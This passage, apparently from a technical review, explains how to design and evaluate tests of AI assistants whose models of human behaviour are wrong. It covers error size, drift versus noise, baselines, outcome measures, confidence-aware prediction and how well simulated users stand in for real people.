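The assistant can combine the two approaches by treating the forecast as one candidate policy and a time-blind rule as another. Dang and colleagues note that standard methods can choose among a small set of policies with regret that grows as √T. In the example, the timetable prevents 35 mistakes in 1,000 cases if the old pattern holds, but a regret of √1000, about 32 mistakes, would cancel almost all of that benefit. Over 10,000 cases, the timetable prevents 350 mistakes and the regret is about 100, so the combination suits a busy hospital better than a single patient's exercise programme.

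## How to design a test for a misspecified human model

To choose between a forecast and a guarantee, or between a simple human model and a detailed one, a designer needs a test in which the human model is wrong in a realistic way. Designing that test means deciding which assumption to break, by how much and in what pattern over time, whether to break several at once, what to compare the assistant with, and what to measure. Researchers have made these choices very differently.

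| Study | How the simulated person departs from the model | Pattern over time | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nofshin and colleagues | one wrong parameter or a wrong map of progress | new parameter value at every step, or a fixed map | reward in the sixth attempt |
| Moore and colleagues | different form of discounting | fixed | reward, missed and needless help |
| Hong and colleagues | mistaken beliefs or a lower discount factor | mostly fixed | error in the inferred reward |
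| Killian and colleagues | any probabilities within given ranges | fixed | largest possible regret |
| Pulick and colleagues | no departure | engagement responds to messages | regret, especially for the worst-served patients |
| Mou and colleagues | accuracy falls below the learned curve | five-step drop | accuracy during the drop |

### Which assumption to break

The simulated person has to do something that the assistant's model cannot reproduce with any parameter values. Otherwise the test measures only estimation error, as in Pulick and colleagues' test, where the simulated patients follow the assistant's own equations. A designer can check this by fitting the model to a very long record of the simulated person's behaviour. If the fitted model gives the right probability for every action, the record contains no evidence of misspecification. The record should include days when the person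 gets help, because a wrong model can fit unaided behaviour perfectly.

The first assumptions to test are those that are probably false and could change the help the assistant gives. For example, exaggerating every mother's response by the same proportion would be a weak test of ARMMAN's assistant, which only has to rank the mothers correctly.

### How large to make the error

Suppose a patient has a goal reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, every session brings progress, and abstaining is worth 0. By the chainworld formula, a patient d steps from the goal exercises when 0.5^d is greater than b/(b + 5), where b is the size of the burden.

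| Burden | Exercises from |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 steps away |
| −1.25 | 2 steps away |
| −2 | 1 step away |

It is better to test a range of error sizes than only a "low" and a "high" one, which can easily miss the point at which the help starts to fail. The patient's behaviour, for example, changes only when the burden passes −0.71 or −1.67. Increasing the burden from −1.25 to −1.65 has no effect, but increasing it further to −1.7 stops the patient exercising at two steps.

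Matching errors by their effect on behaviour is also better than matching them by numerical size. If the burden varies by up to 0.5 around −1.25, the patient refuses to exercise at two steps on about one day in twelve. The same variation in the goal reward never changes what the patient does. The goal reward would have to vary by up to 3 to change behaviour equally often. Nofshin and colleagues used the same noise scale for both rewards, which makes their finding about burden hard to interpret. When choices are noisy, the designer can match errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Hong and colleagues use.

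### The same burdens in a different order

Suppose the exercises become tedious, and the patient's burden grows steadily from −0.5 on day 1 to −2 on day 100. An assistant that fits a single value to the whole period gets the average, −1.25, and predicts that the patient will exercise within two steps of the goal. This is too pessimistic for the first 15 days, when the patient would exercise from three steps away, and too optimistic for the last 22 days, when the patient exercises only at the last step.

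If the same 100 burdens come in random order, the average is unchanged and the model is still wrong on 37 days, but those days are scattered through the programme.

The two versions can end very differently. Suppose the patient is two steps from the goal on day 79, and each skipped day carries a 10% chance of giving up. The assistant offers no help because its model predicts that the patient will exercise alone. If the burden has drifted, the patient skips all 22 remaining days and has a 90% chance of giving up. If the burdens come in random order, a bearable day usually comes soon, and the patient has only a 3% chance of giving up before the next session.

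Drift and noise also call for different remedies. Suppose the assistant could observe each day's burden and based its estimate on only the last ten days. With drift, the estimate would lag by five or six days, and the number of wrong days would fall from 37 to about 11. With random order, the number would stay near 37, because the last ten days contain no information about today. The drift test measures how quickly an assistant catches up with a lasting change, and the noise test measures how well it does when changes are unpredictable, so an assistant can do well in either test and badly in the other.

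A designer can also arrange the burdens in blocks of a week or two to imitate spells of low mood. None of these sequences can represent habituation, because that requires a simulated person who responds to what the assistant sends.

### One error or several

Testing one error at a time shows what caused a failure, which is harder to tell when two things change together, as in the HeartSteps simulation. But errors that are harmless separately can do damage together. In the example, a patient with a burden of −1.6 still exercises from two steps away, and so does a patient with a burden of −1.25 and a discount factor of 0.45. But a patient with both the −1.6 burden and the 0.45 discount factor exercises only at the last step. Errors can also cancel out. A patient with a burden of −2 and a discount factor of 0.6 exercises from two steps away, as the average model predicts.

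The chainworld has eleven parameters, so testing every combination of correct and incorrect values would take 2,048 experiments. A reasonable compromise is to test each error alone and then, of the 55 possible pairs, those that are likely to occur together, such as a heavier burden and less patience after a bad night's sleep.

### What to compare the assistant with

The oracle policy shows how much better an assistant could do, provided the designer states whether the oracle knows each day's parameters or only their averages. A policy of never helping shows how much people achieve alone. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used both to check a simulator in which one AI model gives spoken guidance on household tasks and another plays the person who carries them out. The simulated person completed every task with an oracle assistant and none without assistance, so differences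 in success reflect the quality of the guidance rather than the difficulty of carrying it out.

Always helping is a baseline that is easy to leave out of a test and can be hard to beat. Suppose never helping scores −50, always helping scores −4 and the oracle scores −3. An assistant that scores −4.5 has closed 97% of the gap between never helping and the oracle, but it would score higher if it ignored its human model and helped every day.

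Including a learning method without a human model shows whether the model's assumptions are useful. To compare human models, the designer should also include one with the correct form, as Moore and colleagues did.

### What to measure

Prediction accuracy alone is a poor outcome measure. In the 100-day example, the average model predicts the patient's threshold correctly on 63 days whether the burdens drift or come in random order, but the patient's chance of giving up near the end differs by a factor of about 30 between the two cases. The designer should measure what happens to the person and report it separately for different periods, because an average over the whole programme can hide a bad final month.

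A test that measures only success at the task can miss poor help. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants that watch a simulated person cook and give advice. The person finished the dish in time in 40.7% of episodes with Muse Glimmer and 40.2% with GPT-6 Astra. But two AI judges, which checked the advice against the true state of the kitchen, gave Muse Glimmer a quality score of 21.6 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra 76.0.

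The timing of the help also matters. With a short fixed delay before each reply, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest success rate, 60.9%. When the simulation used each assistant's real response time, Gemini 4 Argon's rate fell to 33.1% and Muse Glimmer had the highest, 42.7%. With real response times, some warnings arrived after the person had made the mistake.

### Checking the model during use

A test before deployment covers only errors that the designer thought of, so an assistant should keep checking its model afterwards. The simplest way is to compare predicted actions with observed ones. If a model gives a patient a 0.8 probability of exercising on each of 20 days, and the patient exercises on 11, the model is probably wrong. If it were correct, 11 or fewer exercise days would occur in only about one in a hundred such records.

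Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, introduced a way for a robot to act on such surprises immediately. Their robot, a small quadcopter, has to fly past a walking person. It models the person as Boltzmann-rational and heading straight for a known destination. β usually represents how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model. When the person does something unexpected, the robot lowers β. This spreads its predictions over more possible paths, so it gives the person more room.

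The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after every movement. Suppose a therapy assistant uses just two values, β = 5 and β = 0, and initially considers them equally likely. In its model, exercising is worth 1 more than skipping. The patient should then skip less than 1% of the time if β = 5, and half the time if β = 0, when the model doesn't help predict the choice. A single skipped session reduces the probability of β = 5 from 50% to about 1%, and it takes seven completed sessions to bring it back above 50%. The robot also moves its probabilities slightly towards equality between updates, so that old evidence doesn't keep them fixed.

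Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive robot with two whose confidence was fixed, one low (β = 0.05) and one high (β = 10). When people walked straight to a known destination, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that wasn't in the robot's model, the adaptive robot generally kept further away from them and still reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

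Later work extends the method to inferring what people want. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, consider a person who pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. If the robot's list of possible preferences does not include distance from the table, an ordinary method picks the listed preference that fits the push least badly. Bobu and colleagues' robot estimates the preference and β together. A low β for every preference on the list suggests that none of them explains the push well, so the robot can reduce how much it learns from it. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) lets both the person's goal and β change over time, and uses parallel computation to keep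 up with the person's movements.

A coaching assistant has no obvious equivalent of flying further away. It could ask the patient what has changed or fall back on a simple rule, such as always offering help. It could also refit its model when its confidence falls, as Fisac and colleagues suggest. The order of the surprises helps to tell drift from noise. In the 100-day example, an average patient two steps from the goal would skip three days in a row only about 1% of the time if the burdens came in random order, but every time near the end of the drift.

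### Errors that cause no surprise

Comparing predictions with behaviour can't detect an error that leaves the behaviour unchanged, such as confusing the chainworld patients A and B when neither gets help. It can miss drift for the same reason. In the 100-day example, the burden could rise from −0.75 to −1.65 without causing any unexpected actions, as long as the patient gets no help. But if help raises the discount factor to 0.8, it works up to five steps away at the start of that rise and only up to three at the end. An assistant that predicts unaided behaviour perfectly could therefore still offer futile help at four and five steps.

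A good test should include at least one error that changes the best help but not the person's unaided behaviour. During use, the assistant should check its predictions separately for days with and without help, and in as many different situations as possible. It needs some days without help to learn what the person would do alone.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. A robot may explain a person's input fairly well with the wrong preference and treat the remaining mismatch as slight noise. This becomes more likely as the list of possible preferences grows, because a more flexible model can explain more behaviour. They expect the robot would need much more input, enough that no single preference could explain all of it, and they call for research on how to ask people for varied input.

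The assistant can't identify the cause from low confidence either. A patient who skips at random, one who has started a different exercise programme and one whose burden has doubled can all produce the same fall in β, but each needs a different response from the assistant.

### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Most of these tests use simulated people, which are also models of humans and can be misspecified. *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of robots that learn when a human supervisor steps in, compared simulated supervisors with recorded human ones. One simulated supervisor stepped in whenever the robot's latest action was poor. Only 11% of the interventions it predicted matched real ones, compared with 8% for random guessing. A simulated supervisor that reacted to a recent lack of progress predicted real interventions better.

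Wang and colleagues compared real people with simulated ones in *InteractiveWorld*. Three people played the role of the person in the simulator and attempted 36 of the 120 tasks with each of four AI assistants. Four AI models did the same. The table compares the three people with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played the person in the main experiments.

| Assistant | Tasks completed by the simulated person | Average for the three people |
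|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 42.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% | 21.3% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the best assistant and Gemini 3.1 Pro the worst or joint worst, whoever played the person. The order of the other two varied, but they were never more than three tasks apart. With Claude Fable 5.1 as the assistant, the simulated person and a real one had the same result on 84.3% of tasks on average, compared with 85.2% for two real people. If the results were unrelated, they would agree on about 52% of tasks, given how often each succeeded.

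This is good evidence that the simulated person can replace someone whose job is to carry out instructions, but weak evidence about ordinary users. The prompt told the simulated person to follow the assistant's guidance instead of their own intentions, so an assistant that wrongly assumes people take its advice would pass this test. The sample is also very small, and Wang and colleagues call the support preliminary.

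Zheng and colleagues had a larger sample and looked at behaviour in more detail. They had 45 people play a cooking game in a web browser. Each completed four episodes alone and nine with help from three unnamed assistants, which they ranked after each round. The AI judges' quality scores agreed with people's preferences in 78.5% of comparisons between two assistants, where chance would give 50%. But the judges scored the participants' own conversations, so this figure supports the scoring method and not the simulated users.

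The evidence about the simulated users is mixed. Zheng and colleagues vary the users' skill, speed, trust in AI and preferences about interruptions. The table shows some of the comparisons with people. An arrow marks the change from one group to another.

| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Words per remark | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Remarks per 100 time steps | 0.39 | 16.10 |
| Assistant's messages that got a quick reply | 2% | 79% |
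| Suggestions followed, high → low trust | 32.3% → 24.3% | 32.9% → 20.1% |
| Remarks asking for guidance, wants many → few interruptions | 47.9% → 20.8% | 44.1% → 17.9% |
| Efficiency, cautious → fast | 73.7% → 76.0% | 9.9% → 11.5% |

Zheng and colleagues found that trust and attitudes to interruption affected simulated users much as they affected people. But the simulated users spoke about 40 times as often as the people did, or 30 times as often with time measured the same way for both. An assistant that learns about its user from conversation would get far more information in the simulation than with real people, so it could seem to correct its errors much faster than it really would.

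Zheng and colleagues give efficiency a similarity score of 0.82 out of 1, although people were about seven times as efficient as simulated users. The score compares only the change in efficiency between groups, which was small for both people and simulated users. Part of the gap in efficiency probably comes from mistakes that the simulation forces its users to make.

An audit of 55 episodes in which people played without assistance found 112 errors of the kinds on the simulation's list and 51 other problems, mostly with the game's controls. The simulated success rate also depended on which AI model played the user. With the same assistant, it was 28.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2.2% for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Absolute success rates from such simulations therefore mean little without a comparison with people.

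Nobody knows a real person's true parameters, so a study with people can't include an oracle policy. It can still include policies that never help, always help or use no human model, and the designer can control how the task changes. In a flashcard app, for example, one group's daily sessions could grow from 10 cards to 40 over several weeks, while another group gets sessions of the same lengths in random order. This would repeat the comparison between drift and noise in people whose effort, habituation and boredom are real, so the designer wouldn't have to model them.
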